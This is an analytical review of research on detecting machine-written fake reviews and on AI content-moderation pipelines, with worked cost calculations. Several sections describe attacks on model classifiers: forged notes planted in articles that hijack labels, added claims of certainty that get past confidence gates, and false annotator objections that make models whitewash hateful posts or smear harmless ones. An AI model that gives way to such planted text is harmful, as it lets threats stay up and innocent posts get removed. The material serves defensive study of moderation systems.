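Language models have since made fake reviews very easy to write, so many recent studies test whether a machine wrote a review. This is only a proxy for authenticity, because an honest customer may use a chatbot to tidy up a complaint and a paid reviewer may write without one.

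### "Hidden Persuaders"

In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) ran three studies on the same 50 reviews of home and kitchen products. Half were real Amazon reviews. OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 wrote the other half from product details and a prompt that the team based on the habits of real Amazon reviewers.

In the first study, 288 British adults judged all 50 reviews and were right 50.8% of the time. They recognised 65.8% of the real reviews and 35.8% of the fakes, which Meng and colleagues describe as being moderately better at recognising real reviews. But the participants also called 64.2% of the fakes real, so their verdict barely depended on which kind of review they were reading.

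Participants rated their confidence in their judgments at 67 on average. Those who were more confident, or who knew more about language models, were no more accurate than the others. Younger participants did slightly better than older ones, and accuracy rose a little during the task before levelling off at around 51.5%.

In the second study, seven leading models of early 2025 judged the same reviews three times each. None was right more than about 50% of the time. On average, the models caught 9% of the fakes, and Grok-3 classified every review as real. ChatGPT o1 had written 25 of the fakes, and it identified a fake once in its 75 attempts at judging them.

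Meng and colleagues conclude that people are better than models at detecting fake reviews, because people caught 35.8% of the fakes and the models caught 9%. But people also called 34.2% of the real reviews fake, so they caught more fakes mostly because they were more suspicious of all reviews. The models' results for each type of review imply that they called about 17% of the real reviews fake, nearly twice the rate for actual fakes.

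The paper also states that all the models had a strong bias towards "real", which isn't true of DeepSeek-R1. That model called 61% of the real reviews fake and 31% of the fakes, so it was suspicious of the wrong ones. Its overall accuracy was 38%, though someone tossing a coin would do that badly on 50 reviews about 6% of the time. (Gemma 3 appears to have done even worse, at 35.6%, but its results for each type of review imply about 43%, so the lower figure is probably a slip.)

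In the third study, the team looked for features that made a review easy or hard to judge. The higher a review's rating, the more likely people were to call it fake, whether or not it was. This didn't help them overall, because the real reviews had slightly higher ratings than the fakes, averaging 4.4 stars against 3.9.

The models relied more on length. They did better on long real reviews and worse on long fakes, as one would expect if they treated detail as a sign of authenticity. The fakes averaged 66 words and the real reviews 36, although a few very long fakes account for much of the gap. A preference for long reviews may explain why several models did worse than chance. Each of these correlations is based on only 25 reviews, so the weaker ones could easily be due to chance.

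The paper's subtitle calls fake reviews "indistinguishable to humans and machines". The evidence for this is fairly good for people reading short reviews without feedback, but much weaker for machines, because the team tested only general models, with one standard prompt and no labelled examples. A site that wanted to detect machine-written reviews would probably train a classifier.

### Detectors with near-perfect scores

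In *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*, Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach (2026) trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to tell machine-written reviews from human ones. They took Google reviews from before 2018, when machine-written reviews were rare, and had a language model summarise each one. Six models then wrote 78,724 new reviews from the summaries, using 50 prompts and 117 tones of voice. On reviews it had not seen in training, RoBERTa's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 99.98%.

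The detector's F1 score also stayed above 99% on reviews from three other models, Phi-4, Grok 4 and Qwen3, which suggests that it had not just learned patterns specific to the original six. The score was equally high for reviews of only 20 to 100 words and for reviews of health apps instead of local businesses. Neither short texts nor new generators are therefore enough to explain the difference from "Hidden Persuaders".

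However, all these tests used the same prompts and much the same procedure for producing and cleaning the text, so the detector may have learned to recognize what those prompts produce. The machine-written reviews in the main collection averaged about 42 more distinct words and 21 more punctuation marks than the human ones, differences a classifier could easily pick up. When the team tested the detector on film reviews from RAID, a collection made by other researchers, the F1 score fell to 40.6%.

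The detector caught every film review by ChatGPT and GPT-4 but missed nearly all of those by GPT-2, a much older model whose text reads very differently. This doesn't quite fit Schäfer and colleagues' suggestion that the subject of a text affects detection more than which model wrote it. At least part of the collapse in performance seems to come from generators that no longer matter much to a review site. A detector trained on all the collections together scored at least 95% on each. That is encouraging for sites that can collect examples of what they will face, but they can't do this for models or prompts they don't know about.

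Detectors that need no training have a related problem. Many of them use a language model to measure how predictable a text is, because machines tend to choose more predictable words than people do. But a text that is predictable to the model that wrote it may be less predictable to another. *A General Method for Detecting Information Generated by Large Language Models* (Mao, Wei and colleagues, 2025) cites the example of one such detector, DetectGPT, which had an AUC of 0.92 when it used the model GPT-J to judge GPT-J's own text, but only 0.60 on text by GPT-2. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen machine text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

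Mao and colleagues then built a detector for unfamiliar material and tested it more strictly than most. They trained it on text from four generators in four fields, such as news and reviews, and tested it on a fifth generator in a fifth field, repeating this for all 25 combinations. Its average AUC was 0.888, meaning it ranked about one in nine pairs of human and machine texts the wrong way round. Eight existing methods scored between 0.561 and 0.840. These results are probably closer than 99.98% to what a site could expect with a new generator, though the generators tested were again models from 2024 or earlier.

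The test collection can matter as much as the detector. Agrahari, Kumar and Singh (2025), in *Can You Really Trust That Review?*, assembled reviews from seven generators and trained a detector that labelled 98.3% of its test texts correctly. Binoculars, an existing detector that they did not retrain, labelled 89% of the same collection correctly, but only about 50% of the texts in three older collections of product, restaurant and hotel reviews.

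Some commercial detectors appear to do better. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared several on texts that included Amazon and restaurant reviews. Only Pangram wrongly flagged no more than 0.5% of human texts without losing accuracy elsewhere. On short texts, its worst result was missing 2% of restaurant reviews written by Gemini 2.0 Flash, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Two competitors did poorly on very short texts and on texts altered by tools that disguise machine writing. Open-source detectors wrongly flagged up to 78% of human texts, according to a brief from BFI, an economics institute at the University of Chicago.

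Machines can often recognise machine-written reviews if they were trained for the task and the reviews resemble their training data. None of these studies ran a trained detector on the 50 reviews from "Hidden Persuaders", which would be the simplest way to find out how much of the disagreement comes from the judges and how much from the reviews.

Even a perfect detector of machine writing would miss a fake review that a person typed. Detection results are also hard to interpret. In *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated*, Pangram describes running its detector on 30,000 prominently displayed reviews of 500 best-selling products. Three per cent would be 900 reviews, of which about 150 could be false alarms if the detector wrongly flags 0.5% of human-written reviews. Some of the rest may come from real buyers who wanted help with their English.

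### Accounts, purchases and timing

A site's operator can check much more than a review's text, including when the reviewer's account was opened, what else it has reviewed, which device it uses and, if the site also sells the product, whether the reviewer bought it. A fake that is convincing on its own may look suspicious next to 20 similar ones posted from the same device in an afternoon.

*JARVIS* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a review filter used by JD.com, a large Chinese online retailer. To examine a review, the filter first finds the 25 most similar ones from the past 30 days. It then looks up the accounts, devices and internet addresses behind them and adds other reviews that share any of these and were posted around the same time. A language model checks all this material for signs of coordination and gives the original review a risk score with an explanation. The site acts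 automatically on high scores and sends reviews with medium scores to its staff.

On a test collection drawn from 300,000 reviews, the filter caught 90.1% of the deceptive ones, and 98.8% of the reviews it marked were deceptive. JD.com's previous system, which already combined text with other signals, caught 83.0% with 95.3% precision. Two detectors designed for machine-written reviews caught only 65% and 60%, as expected, because the collection covered all kinds of deceptive reviews, many of which people write themselves. Performance fell more when Lu and colleagues removed links such as accounts and devices from the evidence than when they removed the similar reviews.

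On the live site, the filter caught 27% more deceptive reviews than the previous system and cut the time staff spent checking each case by 75%. It runs only when review statistics look abnormal or a member of staff asks for a check, so it may never check a single fake that doesn't disturb the statistics. Lu and colleagues don't explain how JD.com decided which reviews in the test collection were deceptive. If JD.com relied on shared devices and accounts, a filter that uses the same clues would have an advantage over one that uses only text. They also didn't test the filter against instructions planted in reviews, although its language model reads review text.

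Fake reviewer profiles post ratings and reviews to push products up or down in a site's recommendations. To detect these profiles, Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur (2026), in *TH-GNN*, combined the text of the reviews with the links between accounts and products and the timing of each account's activity. On profiles created by language-model agents, this method's F1 score was 10.9 percentage points higher than that of the best text-only detector.

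Checks on a reviewer's account, purchase and device make fakes more expensive, since the attacker needs a supply of plausible accounts and perhaps a receipt for each one. But they don't prove that a review is authentic. A seller can refund a real buyer in return for five stars, and then the account, the purchase and the device are all genuine. Purchase checks are also of little use to a site like Google Maps, which doesn't sell the meals and haircuts that people review there.

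### What happened on Trustpilot when new models appeared

Studies of laboratory-made fakes can't show whether businesses use language models to write reviews. In *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026) looked for indirect evidence in 13.8 million reviews from 2023 and 2024 on Trustpilot, a site for reviews of companies. About 60% were verified, meaning that Trustpilot had linked them to a confirmed transaction or experience.

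The team reasoned that if fakers use language models, unverified reviews should change whenever the models become better or cheaper, and verified ones should not. They compared the seven days before and after OpenAI released models or cut prices:

effect = (unverified after − unverified before) − (verified after − verified before)

Subtracting the change in verified reviews removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups, such as a holiday sale. After this adjustment, the average unverified rating fell by 0.017 stars. The share of one-star ratings rose by about a third of a percentage point, and the share of five-star ratings fell by nearly half a percentage point. The effect came from new models, not price cuts.

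Lerman and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that companies use the models more to attack competitors than to praise themselves. They may be right, but the evidence is weak. They could not tell which reviews a machine had written. They had expected machine-written reviews to resemble one another, but neither the similarity nor the length of the texts changed significantly. Angry customers could also have caused the shift in ratings if a new chatbot made it easier for them to write genuine complaints.

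The team also had only the reviews that Trustpilot had left up. If Trustpilot's filters catch fake praise better than fake complaints, the remaining fakes would be mostly negative even if most of the fakes submitted were positive. Lerman and colleagues acknowledge this, and they do not estimate how many reviews on the site are machine-written.

### What removal figures leave out

Trustpilot, like Google and Yelp, publishes figures on the reviews it removes. Its transparency reports, as cited by Lerman and colleagues, say that it removes about 6% of reviews as fake and that its software detects about 82% of those. The software checks hundreds of data points, including unusual account activity and coordination between accounts. Pangram reports that Amazon has said publicly that it flags suspicious review histories and removes machine-written reviews before customers see them.

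The sites' figures are hard to compare. Lerman and colleagues describe Trustpilot's 6% as a share of unverified reviews in one place but treat it as a share of all reviews in another. About 40% of the published reviews are unverified, so if the 6% applies only to those, it would be roughly 2.4% of all published reviews. A site's figure may also include abuse, advertising and reviews posted under the wrong business, as well as fakes.

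A removal count is almost no help in estimating how many fakes remain. Suppose a site receives 1,000 reviews and removes 60, of which 54 are fake and 6 are honest. If the filter catches 90% of fakes, there were 60 of them and 6 remain among the 940 visible reviews. If it catches only 30%, there were 180 and 126 remain. The site would report 60 removals in both cases, but fakes would make up less than 1% of the visible reviews in the first and over 13% in the second.

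A rise in removals from one year to the next may mean more fakes, a better filter or a stricter one that deletes more honest reviews. To tell these apart, a site would have to check random samples of both published and removed reviews, using evidence such as receipts. Outside estimates are rough. A 2023 study for the British government, which Meng and colleagues cite, estimated that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping platforms were fake.

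### What the law requires

A US Federal Trade Commission rule in force since October 2024 forbids businesses from writing, selling or knowingly buying reviews by people who don't exist or who never used the product. It covers machine-written fakes but does not ban real customers from using a chatbot. The rule puts little pressure on platforms to screen reviews, because its ban on fakes exempts those that merely host other people's reviews. It also limits how businesses can use sentiment labels, because they may not hide reviews for being negative and then present the rest as all or most of what customers wrote.

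British law requires more of platforms. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose consumer rules took effect in April 2025, anyone who publishes customer reviews must take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fake ones. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking these rules. The Act sets no maximum share of fake reviews, so a platform can comply without knowing how many it still displays.

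## Experiments on confidence thresholds and reviewer feedback

A site that doesn't fully trust its filter can have people check some of the verdicts, but it needs a rule for choosing which ones. In some systems the reviewer's reply also goes back to the model, which may then change its verdict. Researchers have tested both the selection rule and the feedback, and an attacker can exploit either.

Moderation systems usually use a confidence gate, which sends an item to a person when the model's probability for its verdict falls below a threshold, such as 70%. The gate can catch a mistake only when the model gives the wrong verdict a probability below that threshold.

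### Confidence and ordinary mistakes

Models differ greatly in how well their confidence predicts their mistakes. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) compared six open general-purpose models on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven public test sets. All six were overconfident, meaning they were right less often than their probabilities implied.

Hu then simulated a gate that sent the least confident half of the verdicts to people. For Gemma 2 9B, this cut the error rate from 17.3% to 8.4% among the remaining verdicts. For OLMo 2 7B, which had missed 54% of the harmful items, 24.7% of the more confident half were still wrong.

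Rescaling the probabilities reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. But it doesn't change which verdicts are the least confident, so a gate that escalates a fixed share of items would still pick the same ones. Hu also asked each model to rate its own confidence from 1 to 10. These ratings matched the models' accuracy better than the probabilities did, but the probabilities were better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones.

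Few sites could have people check half of their content. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), which simulated a pipeline of AI and human reviewers, found that platforms' reported staffing was too small to achieve high moderation rates.

Bachar and colleagues looked for a less expensive way to choose which verdicts to send for review. On a collection of English texts from OpenAI, a simple threshold on the model's probability sent 28% to 38% of items for review with six of the seven models tested. Adding a model trained to predict mistakes reduced this to between 16% and 26% for the same six. With gpt-4o-mini, the threshold sent so many correct verdicts for review that the team estimated it cost more than accepting every verdict. The team had fixed the number of errors in this test so that about one verdict in six was wrong. A site whose model makes fewer mistakes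 might need less review.

Neither study was designed to test gates under attack, although one of Hu's seven test sets included jailbreak-style prompts. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured confidence separately on chatbot prompts disguised by jailbreak attacks. The safety model WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% on these prompts, but its confidence and accuracy differed by 34.9 percentage points on average. With an F1 that high, at most about 13% of verdicts can be wrong, so overconfidence can explain only part of the gap. WildGuard must also have been unsure of many correct verdicts, which a gate would have sent to human reviewers unnecessarily.

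### Ranking hijacked answers and stopping them

Yao and colleagues also used their news-sorting task to test gates against planted text. They call an answer hijacked if the planted text moved it to the topic the attacker wanted. They added two smaller systems, which they ran themselves, to the three commercially served models, gpt-6-luna, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash. The results show how a gate can fail, but not how many toxic comments would get past one, because the task was not moderation.

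The team first tested whether hijacked answers were less confident than ordinary ones. They used the AUROC, called the AUC in the studies of machine-written reviews. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen hijacked answer is less confident than a randomly chosen answer to the unaltered articles. With five kinds of planted text in three positions, the AUROC was between 0.86 and 0.90 on four of the five systems. On the fifth it was 0.55, which the team could not distinguish from chance (0.5).

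Despite the four good scores, the gates missed more than half of the hijacked answers on every system. The team set a threshold for each system using 100 unaltered articles, so that at most 5% of these would trigger an alarm, then tried the gates on 200 other articles with the forged editors' note. The gates missed 51% of the hijacked answers on Kimi-K3, 67% on gpt-6-luna, 70% on Qwen3.8-Flash, and 87% to 97% on the two smaller systems.

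An invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a classifier is at least 99% sure of its answers to 90 out of 100 ordinary articles, between 70% and 79% sure of five, and less than 70% sure of the other five. A hijacked answer with 80% confidence ranks below 90 of the 100, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.90. But an operator who accepts only five false alarms per 100 articles must set the threshold at 70%, and the hijacked answer passes. A threshold just above 80% would stop it but double the false alarms.

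In one of the team's real cases, gpt-6-luna gave a sports article a probability of 1.00 for sports. With the forged note added, it gave 0.80 for world news. The thresholds for the three commercial models were between 0.62 and 0.70, so such an answer would pass.

### Claims of certainty

The attacker can also raise the model's confidence. When the team added a sentence to the forged note claiming that the label was certain and asking for full probability, the gates on the three commercial models missed 99% to 100% of the hijacked answers. The AUROC fell only to between 0.70 and 0.79, because many ordinary answers had even higher confidence. In the invented example, a hijacked answer at 98% would have lower confidence than 90 of the 100 ordinary ones but still be far above the threshold.

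Those AUROCs also mean that, on average, a hijacked answer was more confident than 21% to 30% of the ordinary ones. A gate strict enough to catch a typical hijacked answer would therefore also escalate roughly that share of the ordinary articles.

The team wrote the extra sentence by hand, without querying any model, so an attacker with only one try could do the same. Even a claim that the label was certain, with no request for full probability, raised the share of missed hijacks to between 67% and 92%. A program that searched combinations of phrases, using each model's probabilities as feedback, did about as well as the handwritten sentence on the commercial models.

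Getting a second answer didn't help either. Another commercial model, given the same altered article, chose the attacker's topic in 99% to 100% of the cases where the first model had done so. When the team asked the same model again, with a reworded question and the topics in a different order, it repeated the attacker's answer every time. A site that compares two models' verdicts could miss this attack because both models read the same planted text.

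The figures for the forged note alone are imprecise because a few articles determine where each threshold falls. The plausible range for a single model runs from as low as 21% to as high as 100%. Across four runs with somewhat different articles and thresholds, the gates missed between 42% and 76%. When the note also claimed certainty, the figure varied less, from 92% to 100% across two runs.

### Would a moderation gate do better?

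Low confidence was a poorer guide on the harder of the team's two other tasks, sorting questions into overlapping categories. The AUROC on that task was between 0.57 and 0.75 for the three commercial models, though the team did not test a gate on it. A moderation filter might have the same difficulty, because a comment's toxicity is often harder to judge than an article's topic, so the filter would give more doubtful answers to ordinary comments.

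Yao and colleagues cite two related tests with stakes closer to those of moderation. Azizi and others attacked open guardrail models, which decide whether to allow an AI agent's actions. With a gate that sent 5% of ordinary traffic to review, the guardrails still wrongly let through an average of 56.7% of attacked requests, down from 60.1%. In *JevAdvBench*, the system acted automatically only when a commercial model was at least 80% confident. On questions that the model had answered correctly and confidently before the attack, 13.8% of attacked requests still led to a wrong action.

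These experiments cover text that tries to influence the answer directly. Rewording a message or altering its characters adds no claim of certainty, and may leave a classifier less confident than a planted note does. An operator would have to test a gate separately against each kind of attack, at a false alarm rate the site can accept.

### False objections to correct verdicts

If the gate sends the hostel comment to a moderator, some workflows return the moderator's opinion to the model, which then gives a final verdict. This lets the moderator correct the model's mistakes, but a bad objection can also overturn a correct verdict.

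In *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how easily false reviewer feedback changes a model's verdict. A model first judged whether a post was hateful or normal. It then received the post again, with its verdict and a note saying that a trained human annotator had chosen the opposite label. The team had invented the annotator, and the label in the note was always wrong.

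The notes came in four versions. The simplest stated only the annotator's label. Another added a general rule that made the definition of hate stricter or looser, a third gave a specific reason for the label, and the last combined the rule with the reason. Linguists wrote the rules. GPT-5.1 wrote the reasons, and people checked that they were relevant and plausible.

The posts came from two English-language research collections. The Social Bias Inference Corpus contains social-media posts about stereotypes and prejudice, and the Implicit Hate Corpus focuses on hate that depends on context. The table shows accuracy on the Social Bias Inference Corpus.

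| Model | Before any objection | After a bare objection | After the most damaging objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 83.9% | 80.5% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 84.8% | 64.7% | 43.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 85.6% | 41.8% | 37.6% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 78.3% | 74.2% | 45.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.9% | 52.2% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.0% | 24.2% | 4.2% |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 were almost equally accurate before the false objections, but GPT-5.1 then lost about a quarter of its accuracy and Gemini nearly half. On the Implicit Hate collection, GPT-5.1 fell from 76.2% to 52.7% and Gemini from 76.5% to 32.4%. Accuracy on the original posts is therefore a poor guide to how well a model withstands a false objection. Claude 4.5 had the highest initial accuracy, yet it fell below 50%, the level expected from guessing, when told only that an annotator disagreed.

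Some of the changed verdicts may be correct under the new rules the model was given. One rule told it to treat a post as hateful if it could reasonably reinforce prejudice. A verdict that followed this rule might be wrong only according to the collection's labels. In real moderation, a reviewer may have good reason to tell the model that the policy has changed. The results for bare objections avoid this problem because those notes contained no new rule.

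### Whitewashing and smearing

Smearing usually requires a way to change somebody else's text, but a reviewer's note can get an innocent post labeled "hateful" without changing the text. For that reason, this isn't strictly a label flip, but the effect on the post's author is similar.

Lu and colleagues found that most of their models were easier to push towards "hateful" than towards "normal". The table shows the percentage of its original accuracy that each model lost when the note combined a rule with a reason. The columns for hateful posts measure whitewashing, and those for normal posts measure smearing.

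| Model | Social Bias, hateful posts | Social Bias, normal posts | Implicit Hate, hateful posts | Implicit Hate, normal posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 27.7% | 21.7% | 20.0% | 41.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 28.1% | 51.5% | 29.4% | 64.1% |
| Claude 4.5 | 58.7% | 53.6% | 71.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 8.0% | 66.9% | 4.0% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.3% | 90.4% | 39.1% | 94.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.9% | 89.4% | 99.2% | 93.6% |

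Gemma4-E4B has the clearest imbalance, since it kept nearly all its correct verdicts on hateful posts but changed most of those on normal ones. When Lu and colleagues compared four of the models, the false notes made them agree with one another less on normal posts and more on hateful ones. They suggest this may be because hateful posts often contain clear signals, whereas smearing depends on weak or ambiguous cues that models interpret differently.

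Llama 3.1 8B showed the opposite pattern. The difference is clearer with a bare objection, because the combined note overturned almost all of the model's judgments. On the Social Bias posts, a bare objection reduced Llama's accuracy by 83% for hateful posts and 50% for normal ones.

The team describes these tendencies as stable for most models, but GPT-5.1 was slightly easier to whitewash on one collection and much easier to smear on the other. An operator can't assume that a model will have the same weakness on a new kind of content, and overall accuracy would not show the difference. Operators need the figures for hateful posts if they worry most about threats staying up, and the figures for normal posts if they worry about removing innocent ones.

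The models could also assign high probability to their new verdicts. On normal posts from the Implicit Hate collection that Qwen3-8B had first judged correctly, the average probability of the right label fell from 97.4% to 5.5% after the combined note, leaving the wrong label at 94.5%. A confidence threshold applied after the exchange would probably let most of these verdicts through.

### Second looks and defensive instructions

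Lu and colleagues found that asking the model to reconsider, with a neutral request that argued for neither label, didn't bring accuracy back to the original level. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell by a further 9% to 14%, and Qwen3-8B's changed by less than 6%. They made the request only after an objection, so GPT-5.1's further fall may partly come from being asked to reconsider at all, which can signal to a model that its last answer was wrong.

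The false objection was also still in the conversation when the model reconsidered. An operator could instead start again with only the post and the policy, which would normally restore the original verdict but would discard honest corrections too.

The team tested other defences on Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-E4B. One added a note from another invented annotator who supported the original verdict. On the Social Bias posts, this raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy under attack from 22.3% to 53.7%, slightly above the 50% that a program would score by always answering "hateful". With the note added, the model called nearly every post hateful, so it labelled 99.8% of hateful posts correctly but only 7.6% of normal ones.

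By contrast, instructions placed after the attack tended to help mainly normal posts. Telling Qwen3-8B to set aside the annotator's opinion and judge only the text raised its accuracy from 22.3% to 44.3%, still far below the 75.9% it had before the objection. Telling it to ignore any instructions inside the annotator's reasons raised accuracy only to 28.3%. Gemma4-E4B gained less than 3 percentage points from either instruction.

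Training worked much better. After the team fine-tuned three small open models on examples of such exchanges, the combined note lowered their accuracy by at most about 3.5%. Qwen3-8B, for example, fell from 87.6% to 84.6% on the Social Bias posts. Most of the remaining losses were on normal posts. However, the reported results for the trained models cover only false objections, so a model that had learned to ignore every objection would also do well. A site that wants reviewers to be able to correct the model would need to test correct objections too.

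### How realistic is a bad reviewer?

Every objection in the main experiment was wrong, so the fall from 83.9% to 63.4% isn't a forecast for a site with competent moderators. Lu and colleagues also tested notes that argued for the right label, on Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-E4B. Averaged over both models, both collections and all four kinds of note, these raised accuracy by 14.8 percentage points, while false notes lowered it by 26.5. If reviewers comment on every post and their mistakes are spread evenly, the average effect is roughly:

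change in accuracy = 14.8 × share of notes that are right − 26.5 × share that are wrong

The exchange does more good than harm if reviewers are right more than about 64% of the time. With reviewers who are right 90% of the time, accuracy would rise from an average of 73% to 83%, but the site could reach 90% by adopting the reviewers' verdicts. Letting a model make the final decision makes sense mainly where reviewers are less reliable than that or comment on only some of the posts.

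Reviewers probably make honest mistakes more often than they lie. A hurried moderator may misread a joke or apply an outdated policy, and is more likely to click a button than to write a persuasive argument. The bare objections are therefore the closest match to this kind of feedback. They had little effect on GPT-5.1's accuracy on the Social Bias posts but more than halved Claude 4.5's.

Deliberate sabotage would require a moderator who holds a grudge or has been bribed, or someone who has taken over a moderator's account. Volunteer moderators may also have a stake in the arguments they judge. An outsider could get a similar opportunity if the site has a model read appeals, since the author of a removed comment writes the appeal. The experiment doesn't show how well this would work, because its notes carried the authority of a trained annotator, while a site could present an appeal as the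 view of an interested party.

### When reviewers follow the model

Human review also loses much of its value if reviewers tend to agree with whatever label they see. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 crowdworkers made more than 7,000 annotations on subjective tasks, some of them with labels suggested by a language model. The suggestions made people more confident but not faster. People adopted the suggested labels so often that the distribution of their answers moved towards the model's.

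This can also distort a site's estimate of how good its filter is. When the researchers scored the models against labels people chose after seeing suggestions, the F1 for some labels was up to 0.56 higher than against labels from people working alone. A site that measures its filter by how often moderators overrule it could make the same error, since the rate may be low only because moderators tend to go along with what is on their screens.

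The participants were not professional moderators, who might know the policy better, be more willing to overrule a model, and have less time for each item. *Power Echoes* mentions earlier research in which human moderators relied too heavily on algorithmic suggestions.

In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people to judge disputes between customers and businesses on Dianping, a Chinese review site. Some participants also saw suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had written these themselves, based on the votes of many real users on the disputes.

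Without suggestions, participants showed several biases in favour of the more powerful party. For instance, they could be swayed when one side cited platform rules or offered compensation. The suggestions reduced most biases but strengthened or introduced a few. Because the suggestions came from the majority's considered judgment, the experiment shows that people can benefit from good suggestions, but not how often they would reject a bad one.

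A label flip produces that kind of bad suggestion. If a moderator sees an altered version of the hostel comment labeled "safe", they may look less closely than they would without a label. A site could ask reviewers for their own verdict before showing them the model's, but reviewers would then lose the help that good suggestions provide.

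## A calculation of what a moderation queue misses

An attack success rate covers only texts that somebody has altered. The number of harmful comments a site publishes also depends on how many people bother to disguise what they write, and on what reviewers catch afterwards. A small model can put these together. All its inputs are assumptions, chosen for easy arithmetic, and an operator can replace them with local figures:

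- The site receives 1,000,000 comments a day, of which 1% (10,000) are harmful.
- The filter catches 90% of harmful comments that nobody has altered, and never blocks a harmless one.
- The authors of a fifth of the harmful comments alter them.
- An alteration flips the label of 60% of the comments that the filter would otherwise have caught.

If nobody alters anything, the filter catches 9,000 harmful comments and misses 1,000. With the alterations, it also misses some that it would have caught:

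label flips = 10,000 × 20% × 90% × 60% = 1,080

Recall falls from 90% to 79.2%, so the site now publishes 2,080 harmful comments a day, about twice as many as before.

The table varies the two least certain inputs. Each cell gives the number of harmful comments that pass in a day, with recall in brackets.

| Share of harmful comments altered | 30% flip | 60% flip | 90% flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,135 (88.7%) | 1,270 (87.3%) | 1,405 (86.0%) |
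| 20% | 1,540 (84.6%) | 2,080 (79.2%) | 2,620 (73.8%) |
| 50% | 2,350 (76.5%) | 3,700 (63.0%) | 5,050 (49.5%) |
| 100% | 3,700 (63.0%) | 6,400 (36.0%) | 9,100 (9.0%) |

Laboratory experiments usually alter every harmful text, so their results correspond to the bottom row. On a site where one harmful commenter in twenty disguises their text, even a 90% flip rate lowers recall by only four points.

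A flip rate of 60% is well within the range measured in experiments with reworded text. The share of altered comments is harder to estimate, because a site can count only the alterations it detects. The assumed recall of 90% may be too high. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compiles the figures that large platforms had to report to the European Union for the second half of 2025. Facebook reported a recall of 52% for its automated moderation, Instagram 73%, LinkedIn 87% and X 99%. YouTube reported 0.15% for users' content and almost 100% for advertisements, so the platforms may not all be measuring the same thing.

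If the model's filter caught 52% of harmful comments, Facebook's figure, it would miss 4,800 before anyone altered a word, and the alterations would add only 624. An operator with a weak filter may therefore gain more from improving it on ordinary text than from defending it against attacks.

### What a confidence gate recovers

Suppose the site adds a confidence gate that raises an alarm on 40% of the flips and 5% of the harmless comments. The 40% figure is also generous, because a gate with the same false alarm target caught a smaller share of the hijacked answers on four of the five systems in the news-sorting experiment.

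harmful comments recovered = 1,080 × 40% = 432

harmless comments sent to reviewers = 990,000 × 5% = 49,500

Recall rises to 83.5%, but only about one in 116 comments in the review queue is harmful. If each comment takes 30 seconds to read, moderators need almost an hour to find each harmful one, and reviewing the whole queue takes 52 eight-hour shifts a day.

In the model, none of the 1,000 ordinary misses triggers an alarm. A real gate would catch some of them, since a filter's confidence is often low on text it misjudges. If the gate also caught 40% of these, reviewers would recover 832 harmful comments, but the yield would still be only 1.7%. This is better than chance, because reviewers who read the same number of published comments at random would find about 105 harmful ones.

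Statisticians call this arrangement selective classification. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, trace the idea to a 1957 paper by Chow. They compare real systems with an ideal one that ranks every mistake below every correct verdict. In the model, an ideal gate would send reviewers 2,080 comments, all harmful.

Rabanser and Papernot attribute the shortfall from this ideal to several causes, including truly ambiguous cases, a classifier that is too simple, and a poor ranking of its verdicts. Rescaling the confidence scores does little to close the gap, as Hu also found with moderation models. Some of the shortfall also comes from data that differ from those used to build the system. An attacker creates this difference deliberately by sending unusual comments after the operator has set the threshold on ordinary ones.

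Whether finding one harmful comment justifies 116 reviews depends on the harm the comment could do. Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of an undetected mistake, which they estimated from the business a company loses when dissatisfied customers leave. A review queue then pays for itself only if almost two-thirds of the items in it are mistakes. For threats of violence, a site might still accept a queue in which only 1% of the items are mistakes, because lost business is a poor measure of the harm a threat does to its target.

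Hu compares filters with a similar formula:

cost = share harmless × false alarm rate + share harmful × miss rate × weight of a miss

When harmful content is rare, most errors are false alarms. If 1% of content is harmful, OLMo 2 7B makes the fewest total errors of Hu's six open general-purpose models, even though it misses 54% of harmful items. It remains the best choice until a miss counts about 19 times as much as a false alarm. A buyer who weighs both errors equally would therefore choose OLMo 2 7B, which misses more harmful content than any of the other five models.

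There may also be too few reviewers. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook figures from 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. A gate that flagged 5% of those posts would give each reviewer 200,000 a month. Lykouris and Weng argue against fixed thresholds because the numbers of doubtful posts and available reviewers both vary. Their algorithm sends a post for review only if the expected loss from trusting the model outweighs the delay to other posts.

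The worked model leaves out delay and reviewer error. One of the more detailed simulations, *QUEST* (2021), tracks how long each review takes, how many people have seen the post, and how severe the violation is.

### Why the failure is silent

Without an audit, the site's records give little sign of the attack. Removals fall from 9,000 to 7,920 a day, and a manager might conclude that commenters have become more polite. If harmful comments increased by 14% at the same time, removals would stay at 9,000 a day while the number of harmful comments published rose from 1,000 to about 2,360.

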